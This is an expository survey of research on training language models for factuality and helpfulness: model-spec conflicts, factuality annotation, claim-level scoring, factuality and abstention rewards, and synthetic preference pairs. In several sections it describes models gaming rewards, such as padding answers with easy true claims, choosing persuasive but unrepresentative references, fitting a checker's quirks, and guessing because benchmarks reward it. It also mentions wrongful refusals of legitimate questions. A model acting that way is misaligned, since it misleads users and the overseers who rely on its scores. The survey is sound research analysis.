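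On clearly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, however, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mild. Failures tended to be less serious after safe-completion training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

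*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This suits a developer who agrees with those decisions and only finds the replies too curt, but if the model wrongly refuses a legitimate question, the user still won't get an answer to it.

### When the written rules conflict

Long specifications replace a single trade-off with dozens of principles, any two of which may conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts on a large scale. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph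 promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

Most of the requests came in three versions, one neutral and two in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers counted a request as causing high disagreement if the standard deviation of the scores for either value was at least 1.5, for example if six models scored 3 and six scored 6. More than 70,000 requests caused substantial disagreement.

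The researchers expected models trained on the same specification to disagree most where it was unclear. They tested this by having three language models judge, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. All five answers failed for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and for 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When five quite different answers all violate the Spec, there may be no answer that complies with it.

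In some cases Zhang and colleagues could identify the contradiction. Under the Spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous information. If a request had a plausible research use but carried some risk, complying broke the safety principle and refusing broke the principle of good faith. The researchers give selected examples of such contradictions but do not count them, so the 5.1% is not a contradiction rate. Five models from one company may also fail together because of a shared fault in their training. And since the team designed the requests to be difficult, the failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary conversations.

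A specification can also be so permissive that both good and poor answers comply with it. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. The judges passed every answer, although some added practical safety advice and others offered nothing else. Safe-completion training would reward the more useful refusals, but a check for violations alone gives them all the same result.

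The judge models often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their kappa was 0.42, so some of the apparent failures depend on which model was judging. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the Spec rather than carelessness.

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The model wrote a detailed outline without either subject. o3 passed the outline because it contained no false statements and the parent was entitled to ask for it. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. The Spec did not specify whether a deliberate omission can make an answer inaccurate.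 Like Berlin and Swanda, Zhang and colleagues treat such disagreements as a guide to what the document should clarify.

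## How can an annotator tell whether a long answer is true?

A long answer can contain dozens of separate claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three AI systems write biographies averaging 111 to 155 words and found 26 to 41 separate facts in each. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not, so an annotator often cannot label even a single sentence true or false. Paying freelancers to check one biography cost $4.

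Some claims also take expertise to check. The experts who compared answers for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, even though it was in their own field. That is rarely practical for a developer who needs tens of thousands of judgements. Several teams therefore asked annotators whether the source shown beside an answer supports it, which is easier to judge than whether the answer is true.

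### WebGPT and its references

Nakano and colleagues took most of WebGPT's questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. They gave the model a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a summary of the browser's current state and wrote a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted, which became the answer's references.

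People first showed the model how to browse by answering about 6,000 questions, which took around 15 minutes each. Annotators then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, at around 10 minutes each. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each answer's references were and marked every claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. They then compared the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and gave a final rating for overall usefulness. Unsupported information was meant to count most in that final rating, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the core question.

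Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final rating, and they merged "much better" with "better". They tried having the model predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not make it significantly more accurate. The detailed marks may have made annotators read more carefully, but the reward model never learned from them which claim had made an answer worse.

The best version of WebGPT used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and the team tested it in two ways.

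| | Compared with answers by the people who demonstrated browsing | Compared with the top-voted Reddit answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The detailed criteria used for training | A short page, given to new annotators |
| References | Shown | Removed |
| WebGPT preferred (2021) | 56% | 69% |

Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% result more meaningful because annotators in that test could check claims against references, and the two sets of answers were similar in style. In the Reddit test, annotators had to research any claim that was not obvious to them, which the references were supposed to make unnecessary. Some Reddit answers also relied on links that the annotators were not allowed to open.

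The team measured how often WebGPT's answers were true, which neither figure shows, using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. On these, 75% of the answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. One false answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and the team notes that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources on such questions.

Someone therefore has to decide which sources count as reliable. Nakano and colleagues wrote that they had made difficult judgement calls about this and did not expect everyone to agree. They also warned that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that annotators will find convincing, even if these do not represent the evidence fairly. They expected this problem to get worse as models became more capable.

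### LaMDA and the rewritten reply

For LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues defined groundedness as the percentage of replies that authoritative external sources could support, counting only replies that make claims about the external world. This excludes replies such as "That's a great idea."

Suppose a model gives 100 replies, 40 of them make claims about the world, and sources support 30 of those. Its groundedness is 30/40, or 75%. If it replaced the ten unsupported replies with "That's a great idea", its groundedness would rise to 100%. It would also be 100% if the model made one supported claim and no claims in the other 99 replies. The team therefore also reported informativeness, the share of all replies that make supported claims, which would be 30% in the first two cases and 1% in the third.

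To collect training data, crowdworkers held 4,000 dialogues with the model, totalling 40,000 turns, and steered them towards factual subjects. For each reply, they noted whether it made claims about the world and whether they knew these to be true. If three crowdworkers all said they knew a claim was true, it counted as common knowledge and nobody looked it up. This avoids checking obvious facts, such as that horses have four legs, but it could also let through common misconceptions, such as the tongue map taught in schools.

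For the remaining claims, crowdworkers wrote search queries, read the results and rewrote the reply to match what they found, adding web addresses where they had used the open web. The data therefore contained corrections as well as verdicts, and LaMDA learned to imitate both the searches and the rewriting. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. But Gascoigne had her first solo exhibition in the early 1970s, more than fifty years after Miró's career began in 1918. The model searched for both names and found nothing to support the claim. Its final reply instead mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, and included a link.

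In the 2022 tests, LaMDA had search tools, but known sources supported only 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world, and 65% of the replies that needed a citation had one. Crowdworkers with the same tools did much better.

### Two questions about a quotation

If an answer cites only a web address, the reader has to find the relevant passage. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to give a short quotation with each answer. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only text that appears word for word in the source, so the model cannot invent one.

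Annotators judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the annotator that the whole answer was true. Annotators had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed more information or knew it was false.

An answer can pass only one of the two tests, plausibility and support. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a web page that made the same claim. Annotators judged the answer supported but not plausible, because it didn't explain why.

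GopherCite's answers passed both tests for 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set of ELI5 questions. The reward model was trained on annotators' preferences, but the team could also use its scores as a measure of confidence and have GopherCite say "I don't know" when its best answer scored low. When GopherCite attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers passed on the factual set and more than 80% on the ELI5 set.

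Glaese and colleagues asked Sparrow's annotators the same two questions. Before showing a reply, they also asked whether the model should search the internet. If the reply came without evidence, they asked whether quotations from the internet could have supported it. These extra questions let the researchers identify replies that should have come with evidence but did not. When a question called for facts and Sparrow showed evidence, annotators found the reply both plausible and supported 78% of the time.

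That figure does not measure correctness, so some of the researchers did a small separate check. They collected 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a simpler model that could not search, and looked up the claims themselves. Glaese and colleagues rated 82% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, compared with 63% for the simpler model. Counting only the replies rated true, Sparrow's figure was also 63%. The researchers left out replies they were unsure about and were rating their own system, so the 82% may be somewhat too high. The annotators had also chosen the questions freely, without trying to make the model give false answers.

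### Supported but false

Suppose a user asks how many moons Saturn has. The model answers, "Saturn has 82 moons, more than any other planet," and quotes a 2019 news report that gives this number. An annotator who does not follow astronomy would probably call the answer plausible and supported, since it is on topic and the quotation is genuine and from a respectable newspaper. The answer was true in 2019, but by March 2025 astronomers had confirmed 274 moons.

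Menick and colleagues found stranger cases when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Annotators judged 59.3% of its TruthfulQA answers plausible and supported. When annotators saw the same answers without the quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

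The annotators' comments suggest that they knew the Red Bull answer was not literally true, so clearer instructions would have helped. But requiring the model to quote a source also encourages such answers. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model can easily find a good quotation for the false answer but not for the true one.

Other true claims are just as hard to support with a quote. A reader is unlikely to find a single passage stating that no US president was ever an AI researcher, and would have to check every president's occupations to confirm it. A developer who rewards only claims supported by a quote therefore teaches a model to avoid some true ones.

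### What experts notice

An annotator trained in the subject might catch errors that a quotation hides. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* tested this idea by hiring experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice. The researchers then compared 50 of these justifications with 50 written by WebGPT's annotators.

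The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 for WebGPT's annotators, and treated completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6. WebGPT's annotators more often chose an answer because it was concise or specific, which a person can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups judged different questions and WebGPT's annotators wrote much shorter comments, so part of the difference may not be due to expertise. Both groups most often based their decision on how easy the answer was to follow.

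In one case, an expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly said that blood thinners break them up. In another, about why people go bald on top, the expert preferred the answer that gave two causes to the answer that gave one, but pointed out that both left out genetics. Checking the claims against references would not have revealed that omission, because neither answer made a claim about genetics to check.

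Experts, however, disagreed about which answer was better. Their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers attributed this to the experts valuing different qualities in an answer, not to carelessness. They recommended that developers ask about factuality, completeness and ease of understanding separately instead of relying on a single overall preference as WebGPT's training did.

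### One claim at a time

Min and colleagues made factual accuracy into a score of its own. In their method, FActScore, an annotator or a language model splits an answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. Someone then checks each statement against a chosen source, which was Wikipedia in their study. The score is the share of statements that the source supports:

precision = supported claims / all claims

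Take a longer answer about Saturn:

"Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun and the second largest. It consists mostly of hydrogen and helium, and its rings are mostly ice. It orbits the Sun in about 29 years, and a day there lasts 24 hours. It has 82 moons, of which Titan is the largest. The Cassini spacecraft began orbiting Saturn in 2004 and ended its mission in 2019."

This answer makes ten claims. Three are wrong, because a day on Saturn lasts less than 11 hours, the number of moons is out of date, and Cassini's mission ended in 2017. An up-to-date encyclopedia supports the other seven, so the precision is 70%. If the annotator also used the 2019 news report as a source, it would support the claim about the moons, and the precision would be 80%.

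The score gives every claim the same weight. The earlier answer about paracetamol would score 75% because three of its four claims are correct, although the one error, the gap between doses, is about safety. Min and colleagues state that their method assumes that all claims have equal weight, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because these roughly satisfy the last two assumptions.

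FActScore also ignores everything that an answer leaves out. A model can raise its precision by dropping the claims it is least sure of, or by dropping nearly everything. SAFE, an automatic checker from 2024 that *HalluLens* (2025) describes, looks claims up with Google instead of using a fixed source. Its developers paired it with a score called F1@K, which also rewards an answer for having enough supported claims. K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and the final score is:

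F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here are four versions of the Saturn answer with K set at 10.

| Version | Supported claims | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Without the three errors | 7 of 7 | 100% | 0.82 |
| First sentence only | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.33 |
| Full answer plus ten easy true claims | 17 of 20 | 85% | 0.92 |

Unlike precision, F1@10 can distinguish the second version from the third. The last row shows a remaining weakness of F1@10. The padded answer still contains all three errors, yet it gets the highest score if the checker accepts the extra claims as relevant.

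In 2023, biographies written by InstructGPT had a precision of 42.5%, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Precision was much lower for obscure people than for famous ones. It was also lower towards the end of a biography than at the beginning, so an annotator who checks only the first few claims of an answer may overestimate its precision.

An unsupported claim may still be true. When Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, they found that annotators had mislabelled three, typically because the information was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. For one of the three, the information was on a different page. Automatic checkers have a similar problem. *FactAlign* (2024) presents a checker like SAFE that searches only Wikipedia. Across answers, its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at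 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82.

### Factuality as a training reward

A program that checks claims can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) did this with VeriScore, which extracts claims and searches Google for evidence. The original version took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, but the team cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

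In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to give a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but mostly off the subject, like the padded answer about Saturn. The team's reward therefore has three parts, where F is the number of supported claims and T the total:

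reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator, T, to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality, using a language model to compare the answer with one written by the starting model.

With precision alone, the full answer about Saturn scores 7/11, or 0.64, and its first sentence scores 2/3, or 0.67, so training would slightly favour the single sentence. If the judge prefers the full answer, but not the single sentence, to the reference, then with μ at 0.1 the full answer scores 0.74 and the single sentence stays at 0.67.

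The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of the three parts and averaged the results over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
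| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model with the best precision and the most supported claims wrote the least popular answers. A developer who looked only at the factuality scores would have picked it. The team chose as its main model the version trained with the precision and relevance rewards but not the detail reward.

Even after this training, about 32% of the model's claims lacked support, down from 55%. The Meta team also tested larger open models. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 55% of claims lacked support, compared with 45% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. The rate varied greatly with the questions. R1's was 35% on one set and 85% on another that people had selected for difficulty. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and answered from memory, so the figures are a poor guide to the leading models of late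 2026. Checking the answers by hand was too expensive, and both the reward and the test used versions of VeriScore, so the model may partly have learned to make claims that VeriScore accepts.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much coarser reward. A language model compares the whole answer with documents from the web, and the reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The Saturn answer would get 0 whether it had three errors or one. Giving no credit for partial improvement seems wasteful, but it also means that a model can't raise its reward by padding an answer that contains an error.

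The trained model's long answers had a 39.3% lower share of false claims than those of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it started from, and the number of correct claims hardly fell. Its score on a test of general chat quality fell by 1.4%, while training with a graded VeriScore reward lowered the score by 22.8%. The larger drop resembles what the Meta team saw when it rewarded precision without relevance.

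This reward penalizes only contradictions, so it doesn't penalize a false claim that none of the retrieved documents mention. "I don't know" also always earns the full reward. A model trained on this reward alone could learn to give only that answer, so the method relies on the KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting behaviour. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

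Neither reward checks whether an answer includes the facts that it should. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer by rewarding answers that cover a checklist of facts prepared in advance. It also uses a separate model to score truthfulness, and it needs no search during training. But the checklist contains only facts that the starting model had already learned and could express, so it would not have included the genetics missing from the answer about baldness unless the model had learned about it.

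### When guessing pays

A model that does not know something can still guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the student should always guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models work this way and that developers optimize their models to do well on them. They want the established benchmarks to change their scoring, since a few extra tests for made-up facts would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

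Developers can make the same change in training. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer. With these values, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When a two-level reward treated "I don't know" like a false answer, the model soon almost stopped admitting ignorance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also uses a two-level reward, but it counts "I don't know" as a success, which has the opposite effect.

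A fixed reward for "I don't know" suits some questions better than others. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each question several times, estimates its confidence from the attempts, and adjusts the reward for abstaining accordingly. This beat a fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, but it did not lower accuracy.

In a long answer, a model can abstain from a single claim by leaving it out or by marking it as uncertain. Marking helps an annotator or reader only if the model hedges the claims that are likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. The models' wording distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is random guessing. An annotator who looks up only the claims that sound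 unsure will therefore miss most of the errors.

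## Can preference pairs be built from principles without labelling each one?

Annotators often can't tell which of two long answers is true. But a developer who adds errors to a true answer knows which version is worse, and can make thousands of such pairs without asking anyone to compare them. Rosset and colleagues built pairs this way in 2023 for truthfulness and their four other principles. They used the term "axiom" for a way of producing two answers to a question so that one should be better on a named principle.

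### Six recipes

The table applies the six axioms to one question, "Why does bread go stale?" The answers are invented.

| Axiom | Answer that should win | Answer that should lose |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | A forum answer with 40 upvotes, explaining that starch slowly crystallizes and makes bread firm | A forum answer with 4 upvotes: "It dries out. Just buy less." |
| Relevance | Any answer to the question | A popular answer to "Why does bread go mouldy?" |
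| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer, using and citing search results | ChatGPT's answer from memory |
| Truthfulness | "Starch crystallizes, and it does so faster in the fridge." | "Starch dissolves, and it does so more slowly in the fridge." |
| Relevant grounding | An answer based on passages about starch | An answer based only on passages about the history of sliced bread |
| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two top answers, one about starch and one about moisture moving into the crust | A forum answer with fewer upvotes than either |

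The usefulness axiom relies on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Upvotes are noisy because people vote for many reasons and popular answers attract more votes. For relevance, the researchers took answers from ten similar questions, excluding paraphrases, which gave them about 40 off-topic answers for each question. They picked popular ones more often, so the rejected answers were not simply shorter or worse written, and a model has to compare an answer with the question to detect that it is off-topic.

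ChatGPT wrote the answers for the other axioms. Models tended to resist requests for false information, so the prompt told ChatGPT to break a good answer into separate claims, corrupt each one, and rejoin them. When combining two answers, ChatGPT could just paste them together, so the researchers discarded combinations that shared too many phrases with the originals. They also discarded those that shared almost none.

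### Training on the pairs

The reward model learns from each pair through a margin loss, where f is the score it gives an answer:

loss = max(0, margin − [f(better) − f(worse)])

For pairs based on upvotes, the margin is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes. With 40 votes against 4, the margin is log10(10), or 1. If the model scores the two answers 1.3 and 0.7, the gap is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing the scores slightly further apart. ChatGPT's answers have no votes, so Rosset and colleagues gave those pairs a fixed margin of 0.25, at which a gap of 0.6 would give zero loss.

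The researchers collected 905,000 Stack Exchange posts on subjects from biology to systems administration, with an average of 3.4 answers each. In every post, at least one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. Each axiom that needed ChatGPT covered only 35,000 to 69,000 questions.

### Do people agree with the recipes?

Rosset and colleagues checked each type of preference pair instead of labelling every training pair. Before training, annotators compared samples of each type, and the researchers dropped any type for which annotators preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

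| Intended winner | Intended loser | People preferred the intended winner |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with relevant evidence | ChatGPT with irrelevant evidence | 89.0% |
| Combined answer | Top-voted forum answer | 80.3% |
| Top-voted forum answer | Worst forum answer | 79.1% |
| ChatGPT with evidence | Corrupted answer | 74.5% |
| Top-voted forum answer | Answer to a related question | 73.9% |
| Top-voted forum answer | Corrupted answer | 61.0% |
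| ChatGPT with evidence | ChatGPT without evidence | 57.4% |

The last row is the most direct form of the groundedness axiom, and it failed the check. The researchers found that ChatGPT could often answer these questions well without a search. The groundedness pairs then had to come from easier contrasts, such as an answer with evidence against the worst forum answer, which a model can get right without using the evidence.

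The other type that failed, answers that ChatGPT had corrupted claim by claim, is more troubling. People preferred these to the top-voted forum answer 39% of the time, while GPT-4 chose the forum answer 87.2% of the time. Many people may have liked the style of the corrupted answers and missed the errors, since they also preferred ChatGPT's ordinary answers to the top-voted ones in 57% of pairs. Checking pairs against people's preferences can therefore remove examples that are correctly labelled for truthfulness.

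### What the models learned

Rosset and colleagues added the axioms one at a time to see what each contributed, training a model of about 220 million parameters for the same number of steps each time.

They first tested how well the models ranked forum answers. For each Stack Exchange question, a model ranked the question's own answers, 3.6 on average, mixed with about 40 answers to related questions. The main measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the position of the top-voted answer, averaged over all questions and here multiplied by 100. A model that always ranks that answer second scores 50.

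| Training pairs (2023) | Stack Exchange, MRR | Reddit's ELI5, MRR | WebGPT comparisons, accuracy | Research questions, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: pick the longer answer | 15.0 | 6.2 | 56.7% | – |
| Usefulness (upvotes) | 31.2 | 11.1 | 51.1% | 38.3% |
| + relevance | 64.3 | 54.5 | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| + groundedness | 65.5 | 55.1 | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| + truthfulness | 65.3 | 55.0 | 55.4% | – |
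| + relevant grounding | 65.8 | 54.0 | 58.6% | 65.9% |
| + thoroughness | 64.6 | 53.6 | 58.1% | 66.8% |

Nearly all the improvement in the two ranking columns came from the relevance axiom. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which takes the whole order into account, followed the same pattern on Stack Exchange, rising from 48.6 to 78.8 with relevance and ending at 79.2.

The MRR of 64.3 mostly shows that the model can spot an answer to the wrong question. The researchers made the off-topic answers in the test the same way as those in the training data. A model that put all the real answers first, but in random order, would score about 61 on questions with three real answers and 52 on those with four. GPT-4 scored only 45.5, but it had to order the whole list from a prompt, without having trained on pairs made this way.

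In WebGPT's comparisons, both answers address the question, so spotting off-topic answers doesn't help. The small models scored between 51% and 59%, and always picking the longer answer scored 56.7%. The best version, with 7 billion parameters, reached only 61.3%. An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 76.5%, but its training data included WebGPT's comparisons.

The small model did better on 500 difficult research questions, such as how ocean warming affects the metabolism of marine life. Annotators compared answers from GPT-4, ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna, some written with the help of a search engine. The model trained on all six axioms agreed with the majority of annotators on 66.8% of pairs, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 called 8.9% of the pairs ties, which seem to count as disagreements. With half credit for ties, GPT-4 would reach about 70%,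 so the very small model came close to GPT-4 but did not clearly beat it.

Relevance contributed nothing to this result. With only the first two axioms, the model matched human preferences less often than a coin toss would, and only 16% of the time when people compared GPT-4's answers with ChatGPT's. Its training data contained only forum posts, and it tended to give low scores to answers written by capable models. Agreement rose once ChatGPT's answers were added to the training data, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with machine-written text and not from groundedness or truthfulness.

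Training on the thoroughness axiom apparently also taught the small model to recognize answers that ChatGPT had combined. After this training, the model preferred the combined answer to the top-voted one in 97.4% of new pairs, although people did so in only 80.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with margins set by GPT-4's scores preferred the combined answer in 59.0%.

Rosset and colleagues did not train an answering model with these scores, so their results don't show whether such a model would become more thorough or only learn to write like the combined answers.

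### Changing one quality at a time

Two answers written separately usually differ in many ways. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce these differences by having GPT-4 Turbo improve an answer from Llama 3 8B with as few changes as possible. They used the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The two versions' vocabulary overlapped by 43%, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote an answer from scratch. The team trained Llama on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, and the revised pairs gave the best results.

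Even a light revision can change more than one quality. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three but also added a remark about the city's fame as a culinary capital. A model trained on that pair might learn to count more carefully or to add praise for Paris.

At Google DeepMind, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model list the qualities that mattered for a question, then rewrite an answer to be better or worse on just one of them. To deal with unintended changes, they also placed pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. If the question is how to mend a bicycle puncture, the true and false answers about bread are equally useless. A reward model that still prefers one of them must be responding to something else, such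 as its length or tone. For these pairs the loss is:

tie loss = −½ × [log sigmoid(gap) + log sigmoid(−gap)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both answers get the same score, and it rises to 1.13 when the scores are 2 points apart.

With this extra data, a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improved from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench. Every version trained with some kind of tie did better on average than one trained only on improved and degraded answers, both on RewardBench and on a test that paraphrases text or adds irrelevant material. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) points out that a tie has no effect if the model already treats both answers equally, so a developer with a limited budget should choose ties where the model wrongly prefers one answer.

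Developers have also used the relevance axiom to build harder pairs. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) prompts a model to slightly alter the question and write a good answer to the altered version. It then uses that answer as the losing response to the original question. For the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia similarly had the stronger of two DeepSeek models answer the altered question and the weaker one answer the original, so the reward model could not succeed just by picking the better-written answer. Nvidia also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers to the original questions, but this did not work. Corrupting one claim at a time, as Rosset and colleagues did, may avoid that problem.

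Recipes for generating preference pairs can easily produce too many in which one reply is obviously worse. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes improving and degrading tutors' replies aspect by aspect to train a reward model that judges maths tutoring. Comparing every poor reply with every acceptable one yielded 52,540 pairs. The researchers cut these down so that trivial comparisons would not dominate, leaving a training set of 11,346 pairs in all.

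### Shortcuts and mislabelled losers

A simple way to avoid labelling is to take every winner from one model and every loser from a weaker one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that this can work even if both models are weak, because the gap in quality between the two answers is enough to learn from. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the winners, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched one trained on Tülu 3's preference data, whose winners came from much stronger models.

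But the model may learn to recognize an answer's source instead of what makes the answer better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared pairs from two fixed models with pairs that a judge had selected from a pool of models. With the same prompts and the same gap in quality, the share of pairs that the models ranked correctly during training differed by about 27% between the two methods. The researchers concluded that pairs from two fixed models contain systematic clues other than quality, and that exploiting these clues held back the models' improvement.

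A recipe for building pairs can also mark good answers as rejected. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) trained a model on documents containing new facts, then built pairs in which a reference answer was always preferred to the model's own. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually correct and differed only in style. Ordinary direct preference optimization therefore pushed the model away from many correct answers, and the model's accuracy did not improve.

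Their remedy was to have a judging model find the pairs that differ only in style and reverse them, so that the model's own correct answer is preferred. Suppose the model's answer contains a factual error in two of five pairs, and the other three pairs differ only in style. Each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3. The two ordinary pairs then push the model towards the reference style with a strength of 2 × 1 = 2, and the three reversed pairs push it away with a strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2, which leaves only the training signal about facts. The cancellation assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair, and it is exact only at the start of training, but accuracy did improve with this method.

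Adding a deliberate error to the losing answer does not guarantee that a model learns to avoid that error. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) took questions about European financial rules and made the losing answers worse by naming the wrong law, citing the wrong article, or inventing a citation or claim. They then trained a small Llama model on 359 pairs and compared its citations with those in the regulators' official answers.

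The F1 score for the model's citations was 0.245 before training and 0.229 after training on all the corruptions together. Training only on pairs with the wrong law gave 0.251, and training on each of the other corruptions alone gave between 0.225 and 0.231. With only 100 test questions, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model learned to cite properly. Judging models still gave all the trained versions slightly higher scores, so a developer who relied on the judges would have seen an improvement.

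### Checking that the principle made the difference

Wang, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, start with a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and have a model write questions for which it might matter. Several models then write 20 answers to each question, none of them deliberately degraded. A judging model scores every answer from 1 to 10 on the criterion, and again on overall quality without seeing the criterion.

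The first check is whether the criterion matters for the question. Answers that satisfy it must score between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations higher overall than answers that don't. "Cite primary sources" would probably fail this check for a request to write a limerick. The upper limit excludes trivial contrasts, such as between an ordinary answer and one in the wrong language.

The second check looks at each pair:

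attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the overall gap

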